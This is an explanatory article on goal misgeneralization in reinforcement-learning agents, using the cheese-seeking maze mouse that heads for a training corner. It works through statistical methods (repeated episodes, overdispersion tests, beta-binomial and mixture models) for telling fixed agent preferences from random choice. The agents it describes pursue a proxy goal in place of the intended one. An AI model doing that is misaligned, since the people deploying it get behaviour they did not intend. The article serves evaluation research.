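# Do Retrained AI Agents Differ in Their Goals, or Does Each Agent Choose at Random?

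## What a split between two goals can mean

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Most experiments on it use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and gradually does more of whatever earned them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In one of them, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in computer-generated mazes, where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

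Reaching the cheese was the intended goal. Reaching the corner was a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earned equally good reward in training but leads to different behavior in new situations. The mouse could still solve mazes, but it used that ability to reach the corner instead of the cheese. A mouse that got stuck against a wall would have lost a capability. The reward was also correct, since the mouse earned it only for reaching the cheese. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a correct reward does not rule out this kind of failure.

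The reason is that the training mazes all had the cheese in the corner, so the best route to one was the best route to the other, and a corner-seeking mouse never lost any reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a maze "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the proxy (here, the corner) is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal (the cheese). Adding a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not prevent corner-seeking, because a mouse that fails only in rare mazes still earns nearly full reward. In the paper's version of the cheese maze, standard training kept producing corner-seekers until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner.

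When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the problem is more broadly called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many exact solutions and no basis for choosing among them. The paper contrasts this with data that favour a wrong answer, where we would expect every model from the same training procedure to show the same defect. Under underspecification, two models can perform equally well on every ordinary test and then behave quite differently in use.

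Each training run produces one agent, and whether that agent heads for the cheese or the corner depends partly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases and partly on chance. The biases are the same in every run and may be strong enough to decide the outcome. Chance enters through the training seed, the number that fixes the random elements of a run. For the maze agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the seed set the neural network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. For the language models in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), it set the order of the prompts and the random draws behind the model's answers, though tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic could redirect training even at a fixed seed.

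### The choice probability of an agent

In each episode, a trained mouse runs through a maze where the cheese is away from the corner, until it reaches one or the other or time runs out. The agent's choice probability, p, is the long-run share of these episodes in which it pursues the intended goal, the cheese. A mouse with p = 1 always goes for the cheese, one with p = 0 never does, and one with p = 0.6 does in 60% of episodes.

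Repeated episodes give an estimate of p, which can't be observed directly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) place each agent in 100 mazes containing the same two objects and record how often it reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither. They call these frequencies the agent's preferences.

A preference in this sense is a fact about behaviour and presupposes no inner state. Similarly, Shah and colleagues say a goal fits a system if its behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or has a "desire" to pursue it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that there is no objective way to measure goal-directedness from either behaviour or a model's internal states. Even the name of a proxy is partly a guess.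 Langosco and colleagues had an agent that ran past a coin to the end of a video-game level. Both "move right" and "move to the wall" fitted its behaviour, and they had to build a wall it could pass through to find out which described it better. Counting arrivals at the cheese is less contentious, because observers can agree on where the mouse went even if they disagree about whether it wants anything.

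### Three populations, one result

Suppose a team trains 100 mice with 100 different seeds and changes nothing else. It tests each mouse once, each in a different maze where the cheese is away from the corner. Sixty mice reach the cheese and forty reach the corner.

Sixty arrivals at the cheese among 100 agents could come from at least three kinds of population. The procedure may have produced sixty good agents that always go for the cheese (p = 1) and forty bad ones that never do (p = 0). The test would then give exactly this result, and all the variation would lie between agents. But if all 100 agents had p = 0.6, about sixty would also reach the cheese. These agents would not differ at all, and any of the forty that went elsewhere might have gone for the cheese on another run. The agents might also form a graded spread with a mean of 0.6, with some at 0.3, many around 0.6 or 0.7, and a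 few above 0.9. There would then be variation both between agents and within them, and no natural point at which to divide the good from the bad.

One test per agent cannot separate these cases, and a short calculation shows why. Let f(p) describe how choice probabilities are distributed among the agents that the procedure produces. The chance that a newly trained agent reaches the cheese in its single test is

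∫ p f(p) dp,

which is simply the mean of p. The shape of f has dropped out. Since each agent supplies one result, the 100 results behave like 100 independent tosses of a coin that lands on "cheese" with that mean probability, whatever the population behind them. More agents do not help. A million mice tested once each would fix the mean to within about a tenth of a percentage point and leave the shape of the distribution exactly as open as before. What breaks the tie is a second test of the same agent, and the variance formulas for repeated tests show how much each further test adds.

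The same question arises in economics and biology. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) notes that varied choices may come from different individuals or from a single decision maker observed over time, and examines when aggregate data can reveal the types behind them. Biologists have found examples both with and without stable individual differences. In *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*, de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) recorded fruit flies turning left or right in Y-shaped mazes. Pooled together, the flies turned right 49.6% of the time, close to the rate expected from a fair coin. But individual flies had their own biases, which varied gradually along a roughly bell-shaped curve, and such differences arise even among animals with the same genes and rearing. In *Social Predation by a Nudibranch Mollusc*, Otter, Gamidova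 and Katz (2025) examined whether sea slugs that feed in company and those that feed alone are different types. They gave each of 24 animals four tests and found no stable individual roles.

All three populations are plausible for trained agents too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed could reverse an agent's preference, and that some agents had no strong preference. A single model can also split its choices almost evenly. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters, and it learned to pick each with probability near 0.5.

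### Choices that only look random

A mouse with p = 0.6 may choose at random, as if tossing a weighted coin, but it may also follow a fixed rule. Suppose it always goes for the cheese when the cheese is close and for the corner when the cheese is far away. If the tester selects mazes so that the cheese is close in 60% of them, then p = 0.6, even though nothing about the mouse's choice is random.

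To distinguish chance from context-dependence, let q(x) be the probability that a given agent goes for the cheese in maze x. The agent's choice probability p is the average of q(x) over the test mazes. An average of 0.6 can come from pure chance, with q(x) = 0.6 in every maze, or from pure context-dependence, with q(x) = 1 in 60% of mazes and q(x) = 0 in the rest. Intermediate cases are also possible, such as an agent that usually takes nearby cheese and occasionally takes distant cheese.

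p therefore depends on the test mazes as well as the agent. The same mouse will have a lower p in larger mazes, where the cheese tends to be farther away. Before attributing variation within an agent to chance, researchers therefore need to check whether features of the maze predict which goal the agent pursues. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports this check for a single network that ran to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Maze features predicted that network's goal to a useful degree.

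What a split means also depends on how the agent turns its network's output into actions. Many agents compute a probability for each possible move and then draw one at random, so the same agent can take different routes through the same maze. If the operator has the agent always take the most likely move, and the maze contains no randomness, the agent takes the same route through that maze every time. Any remaining variation must then come from differences between mazes.

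### What hangs on the answer

Suppose someone has to pick one of the 100 mice and put it to work. If they pick at random, the chance that it ends its first episode at the corner is 40% in every population. But the explanation affects what testing and retraining can achieve.

If preferences are fixed, one episode with the cheese away from the corner is enough to reveal an agent's goal, and an agent that passes will keep passing. If it fails, the team can train another with a new seed. Each attempt has a 60% chance of success, so three in a row would all fail only about 6% of the time (0.4³). Skipping the test is dangerous because a corner-seeking mouse, and every copy of it, will go to the corner whenever the cheese is elsewhere. A developer who retrains a good agent for some routine reason also has to test the new one, because it may not share the old one's goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek give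 a similar warning about findings on any one trained model.

If every mouse has p = 0.6, a pass doesn't distinguish one mouse from another. Each will pursue the proxy in about 400 of every 1,000 episodes, and retraining produces another mouse with the same p. Requiring a longer run of passes can't find a better mouse and will usually reject them all. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives the chance that k independent trials all succeed as θᵏ, where θ is the chance that each one succeeds. For ten tests that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so most likely none of the 100 mice will pass all ten. Any remedy has to come from changing the training, for example by including more mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

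A graded spread lies between these cases, and its exact shape determines how much testing helps. For example, the density 12p²(1 − p) has a mean of 0.6 and puts about 86% of agents between p = 0.3 and p = 0.9.

| Population | Agents that pass ten tests in a row | Later episodes in which those agents pursue the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 agents with p = 1, 40 with p = 0 | 60% | 0% |
| All agents with p = 0.6 | 0.6% | 40% |
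| Graded spread with mean 0.6 | 6.6% | 13% on average |

With the graded spread, ten tests pick out better-than-average agents, and training more agents to choose from is worthwhile. But the selected agents still go to the corner in roughly one in eight later episodes. Someone who assumed fixed preferences would wrongly take ten passes as proof that an agent never goes there.

Common evaluation practice is unlikely to reveal these differences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published scores for AI agents too often rest on a single run of each task. A single run is enough to estimate an average, but the average is the same in all these populations.

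Context-dependent choice complicates testing further because the result depends on which mazes the tester uses. A mouse can pass ten runs in one maze where the cheese is close, yet head for the corner as soon as the cheese is farther away. Testing it in ten fresh mazes would reveal this much more often. If its rule sends it to the cheese in 60% of mazes, it passes all ten only 0.6% of the time, the same as a mouse that chooses the cheese at random with a 60% chance. Unlike the random mouse's failures, however, its failures are predictable, so an operator who learns the rule can avoid them by keeping the mouse to mazes where the cheese is close.

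## What repeated tests of each agent can identify

### One test per agent

Suppose a team tests N agents once each and K of them reach the cheese. Let μ be the mean of p across all the agents that the training procedure might produce. A newly trained agent reaches the cheese with probability μ, whatever the shape of f. Separate training runs are independent, so the probability of any particular list of N results is

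μᴷ(1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᴷ.

The distribution f appears here only through its mean. Two populations with the same mean therefore give every possible list of results the same probability, so no statistical method can tell them apart. For example, someone who starts out thinking that fixed preferences are twice as likely as identical coin-flippers, both with μ = 0.6, should still think so after testing a million mice once each.

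A histogram of the results is misleading because each mouse has been run only once, so it scores either 0% or 100%. Even identical mice that all choose at random would look perfectly divided into good and bad agents. The team needs to run the same mice again to compare each mouse with itself.

### How far the counts spread

Let each mouse run n episodes, and let X be the number in which it reaches the cheese. The standard theory assumes that a mouse with a given p has the same chance p in every episode, and that one result does not affect the next. A tester can meet this assumption by drawing a fresh maze at random for each episode, always from the same pool. Even a mouse that follows a strict rule about distance then has chance p each time, because the tester's draw supplies the randomness. (For the same reason, the counts cannot show whether variation within an agent comes from chance or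 from context.)

Ten runs through a single maze do not meet the assumption, because an agent that always takes its most likely move would repeat one result ten times and appear to have a fixed preference. Giving every agent the same set of mazes also weakens the assumption, since the agents then share whatever is peculiar to those mazes. The analyst also has to decide how to treat episodes that end at neither goal. If the analyst drops them, p becomes the chance of cheese among episodes that reached either goal, and some agents will have fewer usable episodes than others.

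Under the assumption, X varies for two reasons. A mouse with a given p has good and bad luck, which contributes a variance of np(1 − p), as for n tosses of a coin. Mice also differ in p, and so in their expected counts, np. The law of total variance adds the average variance from luck to the variance of the expected counts:

Var(X) = E[np(1 − p)] + Var(np).

Write σ² for the variance of p. Since E[p²] = μ² + σ², the luck term equals nμ(1 − μ) − nσ². The other term is n²σ². Together they make nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1)σ². Now define ρ as σ² divided by μ(1 − μ), and the formula becomes

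Var(X) = nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

When n = 1, the term containing ρ vanishes, leaving the one-test result. With more episodes, any differences between agents inflate the variance, and the inflation grows with n.

ρ lies between 0 and 1. For any p in that range, p² is no larger than p, so E[p²] cannot exceed μ and σ² cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). ρ is 0 when every agent has the same p, and it is 1 only when p² = p for every agent, so that each p is exactly 0 or 1, as with fixed preferences. ρ is the share of the variance in single results that lies between agents. It also equals the correlation between two results from the same agent, called the intraclass correlation. The graded population with density 12p²(1 − p) has σ² = 0.04, so its ρ is 0.04/0.24, or one sixth. The other five sixths of the variance lies within agents, even though the agents range from poor to excellent.

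### Two tests of each agent

A second test is enough to separate fixed preferences from identical coin-flippers. An agent with choice probability p gives the same result twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) across agents is μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), so the chance that two results from one agent agree is

1 − 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

At μ = 0.6 this gives 52% for identical coin-flippers and 100% for fixed preferences. For the graded population it gives 60%.

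With 100 mice, the standard error on the number whose two choices agree is about five. Fixed preferences would therefore be easy to detect, and a single mouse that went to the cheese once and the corner once would refute the claim that every mouse's preference is strictly fixed. Distinguishing 52% agreement from 60% is harder, and takes about 300 mice for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level.

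We can estimate ρ by solving the same formula for it. If 20 of 100 mice get different results in their two tests and 60% of all results are cheese, the estimate is 1 − 0.20/0.48, or about 0.58.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give an extreme example with coins. Someone tosses a large number of coins twice each, and about a quarter of them land on each of the four possible sequences (HH, HT, TH and TT). Heads and tails balance overall, so the average coin must be nearly fair. If the coins differed much in their chance of heads, noticeably more than half would have landed the same way twice, so almost every coin must be nearly fair. That includes the coins that landed heads twice, even though someone who saw only those two tosses might estimate that they always land heads.

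Results from other agents can therefore change what one agent's record means. The best linear estimate of an agent's p is μ + w(X/n − μ), where the weight on the agent's own record is

w = nρ/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For example, a mouse from a population with μ = 0.6 might reach the cheese in both of two episodes. If all mice are identical, w = 0 and the estimated probability that it reaches the cheese again stays at 0.6. In the graded population, w = 2/7 and the estimate rises to 0.71. If preferences are fixed, w = 1 and the mouse will always go for the cheese.

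Some real populations turn out to be nearly uniform. Tian and colleagues tested whether some litters of dogs lean towards male or female puppies, using a Norwegian Kennel Club dataset of about 8,000 litters and basing their estimates on litters of at least ten. They estimated the mean of p at 0.497 and the mean of p² at 0.249, where identical fair coins would give 0.5 and 0.25. With a dataset of this size, they could not distinguish the litters from a population in which every puppy has an even chance of being male.

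### Testing for overdispersion

With more than two episodes per agent, the usual check compares the observed spread of the counts with the spread that identical agents would produce. Let μ̂ be the overall share of episodes that end at the cheese, and Xᵢ the count for agent i. The test statistic is

T = Σ(Xᵢ − nμ̂)² / [nμ̂(1 − μ̂)].

If all agents have the same p, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. For 100 mice, T then averages 99 and exceeds 123 about 5% of the time, so a larger value is evidence of overdispersion. An estimate of ρ is [T/(N − 1) − 1]/(n − 1).

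For 100 mice with ten episodes each and μ = 0.6, the three populations look like this:

| Population | ρ | Chance that two results agree | Standard deviation of the count in ten episodes | Typical value of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents with p = 0.6 | 0 | 52% | 1.5 | 99 |
| Graded spread, density 12p²(1 − p) | 1/6 | 60% | 2.4 | about 250 |
| Fixed preferences | 1 | 100% | 4.9 | 1,000 |

The graded population, which was hard to detect with two tests, is now unmistakable. With only one episode per agent, T equals N whatever the results, so the test can't show whether the agents differ.

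The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when μ is so close to 0 or 1 that hardly any agent shows both outcomes. Simulation is safer there, and it also works with unequal numbers of episodes. The analyst gives every simulated agent the same p = μ̂, generates as many results for each as the real agent had, and calculates the spread. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often identical agents would produce a spread at least as large as the real one.

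Agents may differ even if the result is below the threshold. With 100 mice and ten episodes each, the test detects a standard deviation in p of 0.1 about four times in five, and it will often miss anything smaller. With 100 episodes each, it detects a standard deviation of about 0.03 equally often. Very large experiments can make a trivial difference statistically significant, so the estimate of ρ matters more than whether the test rejects. Two distinct groups and a graded spread can both produce a large T, and telling them apart requires a model of f.

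### Left and right turns in fruit flies

Biologists have run this test on fruit flies, including inbred laboratory strains whose members are genetically almost identical. *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila* (Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort, 2015) examined whether flies turned left or right, and an earlier version of the paper (Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort, 2014) describes the method. Each fly walked alone for two hours in a small, symmetrical, evenly lit Y-shaped maze while a camera tracked it. Every pass through the centre counted as one choice. A fly typically made hundreds of choices, and the project covered more than 25,000 flies and 16 million turns.

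The flies in each strain turned right about half the time on average, and recording one turn per fly would have shown only this average. But in a common laboratory strain called Canton-S, 23.5% of flies turned right more than 70% of the time or less than 30% of the time. If a fly were equally likely to turn left or right at each of 400 turns, its score would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 70% is eight standard errors from 50%.

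Buchanan and colleagues compared the flies with a null model in which each fly made its actual number of turns but all had the same probability of turning right. Under this model, the probability of so much spread among the flies was below 10⁻¹⁶ by a chi-squared test of the variance and below 10⁻⁴ by a resampling test. They also found that successive turns were essentially independent, as the model assumes.

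The differences could still have come from the mazes, for example if some flies had followed a scent trail. The team therefore stored flies individually and tested them again in different mazes. Scores correlated at 0.81 between consecutive days and at 0.57 four weeks apart. Flies that could not smell varied just as much as the others. Buchanan and colleagues also report that two left-biased parents did not have left-biased offspring, so the bias did not come from genes. Whatever set it is therefore a fair analogue of the training seed.

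Hundreds of turns per fly made the differences between flies obvious, but a small experiment could easily have missed them. If the Canton-S biases follow a bell curve, the 23.5% figure implies a standard deviation in p of about 0.17 and a ρ of only about 0.11. Two turns by the same fly would then agree about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for fair coins, and testing 100 flies with two turns each would probably not have revealed the difference.

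The weight w is also the expected correlation between two separate sets of n tests on the same individuals. With ρ = 0.11 and 400 turns per session, w is about 0.98. If the retested flies were as varied as the Canton-S strain, sampling error can't explain a correlation as low as 0.81 after one day, so the flies' biases must have shifted a little overnight. An agent whose parameters stay fixed after training can't drift in this way, so it is easier to study than a fly.

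Strains can also have the same average but differ in spread. Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability*, tested 159 inbred lines of flies, with about 110 flies per line and 413 turns per fly. The lines did not differ significantly in average turning, but strongly biased flies were common in some lines and rare in others. Crossing two high-variability lines produced offspring that varied just as much. Disrupting one gene, *Ten-a*, which is involved in forming connections between neurons, widened the spread without changing the average.

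So the spread was a property of the strain, just as ρ is a property of a training procedure. A change to a training procedure might similarly make it produce a mixture of very good and very bad agents instead of near-identical ones, and a developer who tracked only the average share of intended-goal episodes would not notice if it stayed at 60%.

### What further episodes reveal

The mean and ρ do not determine the whole distribution of p. The probability that an agent reaches the cheese in exactly k of n episodes is

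C(n, k) E[pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k episodes out of n. Multiplying out the bracket leaves only powers of p up to pⁿ. The counts therefore depend on the population only through E[p], E[p²] and so on up to E[pⁿ], which are the first n moments of p. Anything about f that these moments leave open remains open however many agents the team tests.

Tian and colleagues estimate each moment by counting combinations of episodes. For E[p²], they calculate the share of all pairs of an agent's episodes in which both ended at the cheese, then average this share over the agents. An agent that reached the cheese in seven of ten episodes has 21 such pairs out of 45, so it contributes 0.47. Squaring its success rate would instead give 0.49, and squaring slightly overestimates p² on average because random variation in the success rate raises the average of its square.

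With two tests per agent, only the mean and the variance are visible. These three populations all have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04:

- the graded population with density 12p²(1 − p)
- half the agents with p = 0.4 and half with p = 0.8
- 20% of the agents with p = 0.2 and 80% with p = 0.7

In all of these populations, two results from the same individual agree 60% of the time, so testing each individual twice cannot distinguish the populations, however many are tested. The difference matters to an operator who could identify and discard the worst fifth of agents. All the remaining agents in the last population would have p = 0.7, but three eighths of those in the half-and-half population would still have p = 0.4.

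A mixture of k groups has 2k − 1 unknowns, which are the k choice probabilities and k − 1 of the proportions, since the proportions must add up to 1. Running n tests per agent gives n moments, so the team needs at least 2k − 1 tests per agent. Two groups need three tests and three groups need five. This number is also sufficient in principle. If two k-group mixtures had the same first 2k − 1 moments, the difference between them would put weight on at most 2k values of p. The matching moments, together with the fact that each mixture's proportions add up to 1, would impose 2k independent linear conditions on those weights. These conditions force every weight to be zero, so the two mixtures must be identical.

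The rule assumes that the k groups exist. With exactly 2k − 1 tests per agent, some k-group mixture matches the moments of any population, even a smooth one. For instance, three tests per mouse cannot distinguish the graded population from one in which 43% of mice have p = 0.37 and 57% have p = 0.77. A team could fit two groups to the graded mice, get a perfect fit, and wrongly conclude that there were two kinds of mouse. The team would need at least four tests per mouse to find evidence against that conclusion.

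Telling two populations apart can take a very large number of agents, even when it is possible in principle. With three tests per mouse, the graded population differs only slightly from the half-and-half mixture of p = 0.4 and p = 0.8. All three tests end at the cheese for 28.6% of the graded mice and 28.8% of the others. Distinguishing them reliably would take roughly 20,000 mice with three tests each, or a few dozen with 100 tests each. About 17% of the graded mice have p between 0.55 and 0.65, whereas a mouse with p = 0.4 or p = 0.8 would almost never reach the cheese in 55% to 65% of 100 tests.

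### Recovering the whole distribution

If each agent is tested only a few times, a histogram of the agents' success rates is too wide an estimate of f, because luck adds to the real spread. For example, when de Bivort and colleagues measured turning bias in flies, the distribution had a bell-shaped main peak and small extra peaks near 0 and 1, which could easily be mistaken for flies with fixed preferences. Most flies in the extra peaks had made fewer than 50 turns, and the researchers suggest that undersampling may have created those peaks.

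Better methods use the counts to estimate the distribution of p across agents. F. M. Lord studied this problem in the 1960s for psychological tests, where many people each answer a few questions and the researcher wants to know how ability is distributed. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) analyse maximum likelihood, which searches all possible distributions of p for one that makes the observed counts most probable. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount the agents' estimated choice probabilities would have to shift to match the true distribution. If every agent has p = 0.5, an estimate that puts them all at 0.45 has an error of 0.05, and one that puts half at 0 and half at 1 has an error of 0.5.

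With raw success rates, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, however many agents there are. Vinayak and colleagues show that maximum likelihood achieves 1/n when n is at most about log N, and 1/√(n log N) over a range of larger n that depends on N. No method can do much better than 1/n, since Tian and colleagues proved that every method has an expected error above 1/(4n) on some populations, even with unlimited agents.

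These results apply to very large populations and leave constants unspecified, so they don't tell a team with 100 agents what error to expect. For 100 agents, the square root of the logarithm is only about 2, which suggests a modest gain over raw rates. The method of Tian and colleagues has worked well in practice on a much larger population. They estimated how the chance of a late departure varied among 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each. Estimates based on six or ten records per flight closely matched the distribution in the full records. Vinayak and colleagues caution that, because of the limit on moments, many different distributions can fit the counts equally well, so a smooth curve or a pair of spikes in the output may be just one of them.

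### Dividing a budget between agents and episodes

A team that can afford a fixed number of episodes has to choose between testing more agents and testing each one for longer. The right choice depends on what it wants to know. The variance of the overall success rate is

μ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(Nn).

For a fixed total number of tests Nn, this is smallest at n = 1, so testing each agent once is the best design for measuring the average. However, one test per agent gives no information about how agents differ.

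How precisely the team can estimate a particular agent's p depends on the number of episodes, n, it runs with that agent. The standard error of the agent's success rate is √[p(1 − p)/n]. At p = 0.5, this is 0.16 for 10 episodes, 0.05 for 100 and 0.016 for 1,000. An agent that scores 60% in 10 episodes could easily have a p of 0.4 or 0.8.

An intermediate number of episodes per agent is best for estimating ρ. A standard approximation for this number is 1 + 1/ρ, which is about 7 for the graded population and about 100 if ρ is 0.01. The table gives approximate standard errors for several ways of dividing 1,000 episodes among agents from the graded population.

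| Agents × episodes each | Error in the overall average | Error in ρ | Error in one agent's rate, at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.015 | no estimate possible | 0.5 |
| 500 × 2 | 0.017 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.20 | no estimate possible | 0.016 |

Testing 100 agents for ten episodes each is a sensible start for someone who does not yet know which explanation is right. This design loses little precision on the average and gives the best estimate of ρ in the table. Testing ten agents for 100 episodes each would measure those ten well, but would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no example of a type that makes up a tenth of the population.

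The calculation changes when training an agent takes much more compute than testing it, as it usually does. Suppose one training run takes as much compute as R episodes. Even for estimating the average, the best number of episodes per agent is then √[R(1 − ρ)/ρ]. With R = 1,000 and ρ = 1/6, that is about 71. Once a team has trained an agent, running a few dozen more episodes adds little compute, so there is little reason to test it only once.

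A team may also use the results so far to decide how long to keep testing each agent. Lee and Valiant (2021), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, study how to estimate the share of coins that favour heads when each coin's chance of heads is either at least ½ + Δ or at most ½ − Δ. Classifying a coin with reasonable accuracy takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses, which is about 11 if every coin's chance of heads is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and 400 if the limits are 0.45 and 0.55. After that, each further toss of the same coin adds less information, and it is better to toss a new one.

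When one kind of coin is rare, their method soon stops tossing coins that seem to be the common kind and keeps tossing those that seem to be the rare kind, so it needs fewer tosses than any fixed schedule. When both kinds are common, as with 60 good mice and 40 bad ones, a fixed schedule does about as well. The method also assumes that no coin's probability of heads lies between ½ − Δ and ½ + Δ. In the graded population, about 30% of mice have p between 0.4 and 0.6, and testing them more would only confirm that they belong to neither kind.

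## Telling two groups from a graded spread

A large T does not show whether the mice form two groups or a graded spread. Psychologists face a similar problem with response times and ratings. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) notes that bimodality often results from two underlying processes, but that it is unclear which test for it should be the gold standard. Groups are at least plausible for trained models, since *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that some language-model skills are bimodal across training seeds.

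### Three models of the counts

Each of the usual models assumes a shape for f, the distribution of p across agents, and uses it to calculate the probability that an agent reaches the cheese in x of n episodes.

A finite binomial mixture assumes that there are K groups and that all the agents in group j share one choice probability, pⱼ. If that group makes up a share πⱼ of the population, then

P(X = x) = Σⱼ πⱼ C(n, x) pⱼˣ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

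Analysts usually fit the mixture model with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess at the shares πⱼ and choice probabilities pⱼ, and uses each agent's count to calculate how likely it is to belong to each group. It then recalculates each pⱼ as the success rate across all agents, weighted by their probabilities of belonging to group j, and each πⱼ as the average of those probabilities. Repeating the two steps improves the fit until it levels off. The fit can level off at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so analysts try several starting guesses. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows that with two groups and only two trials per individual, the likelihood has a ridge of solutions that fit about equally well.

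The beta-binomial model has no groups. It assumes that p varies continuously, with a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The mean is a/(a + b) and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). When a and b are both above 1, the density has a single hump, and when both are below 1 it is U-shaped, with most agents near 0 or 1. The graded population with density 12p²(1 − p) is the case a = 3, b = 2. The probability of each count is

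P(X = x) = C(n, x) B(x + a, n − x + b)/B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. A standard numerical optimiser finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable.

The logit-normal model also assumes a continuous spread, but describes it in log-odds, z = log[p/(1 − p)], which follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s². The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, 2.2 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. This is a random-effects model, because each agent gets its own random shift in log-odds. The probability of a count has no simple formula, so software adds up the binomial probabilities over a fine grid of values of z. But the analyst can add terms for features of each maze, such as the distance to the cheese, and so model single episodes instead of totals.

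One looser model assumes only a U-shaped distribution. Ye and Bickel (2021) used it in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* to study a method that repeatedly clusters genes and counts how often each one lands in the same cluster as a set of reference genes. They chose it because the histograms of these counts were U-shaped, and they estimated the cutoffs where the arms of the U end. Another looser model keeps the groups but lets p vary within each. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this model to repeated judgments by language models. It is probably more realistic for trained agents too, since different seeds are unlikely to give two agents exactly the same p. But with two such groups, the model has five unknowns instead of three, and a small experiment may not provide enough data to estimate them all.

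### An example with ten episodes

Suppose 60% of mice have p = 0.95 and 40% have p = 0.05, for a mean of 0.59. The table compares the counts this population would produce in ten episodes with those from three other populations that have the same mean.

| Population | Reach the cheese 0 or 1 times | 2 to 8 times | 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents with p = 0.59 | 0.2% | 96% | 4% |
| Two groups, p = 0.95 and p = 0.05 | 37% | 9% | 55% |
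| Beta with one hump (a = 2.95, b = 2.05) | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| U-shaped beta (a = 0.144, b = 0.100) | 33% | 17% | 51% |

The first three are easy to tell apart, even with a few dozen mice. Among 100 mice, about 55 would reach the cheese nine or ten times if there were two groups, 17 if the mice followed the one-humped beta distribution, and 4 if they were all identical.

The U-shaped beta is harder to distinguish from the two groups because it also has the same variance, and therefore the same ρ and the same typical T. But about 11% of its mice reach the cheese three to seven times, compared with 1% in the two-group population, because a continuous spread always includes some mice with middling preferences. Only 5% reach it exactly nine times, compared with 19% for the two groups, because most of its mice that usually reach the cheese have p very close to 1 and hardly ever miss.

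With 100 mice, these differences are decisive. Fit is usually measured by the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed counts. If the two groups are real, the two-group model's log-likelihood is on average more than 20 higher than that of the best-fitting beta-binomial, which means the counts are several hundred million times more probable under the two-group model.

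Groups that lie closer together are much harder to establish. Suppose the mice's values of p really follow the density 12p²(1 − p), and a team fits both models to 100 mice with ten episodes each. The best two-group mixture puts roughly 43% of mice at p = 0.38 and the rest at p = 0.77. The beta-binomial fits better by only about two units on average, and that difference varies by chance by about two units between experiments, so the two-group mixture could easily fit slightly better even though the groups do not exist.

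### Comparing the fits

Models with more unknowns tend to fit better whether or not they are true, so a comparison has to correct for this. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of agents from a model's log-likelihood for each unknown, which is 2.3 units for 100 mice. A two-group mixture has three unknowns and a beta-binomial has two, so BIC favors the mixture only if its log-likelihood is at least 2.3 units higher. The mixture would easily meet this threshold if the groups were at 0.05 and 0.95. But if the groups were at about 0.37 and 0.77, its average advantage would be only about three units, and BIC would select the wrong model in many experiments.

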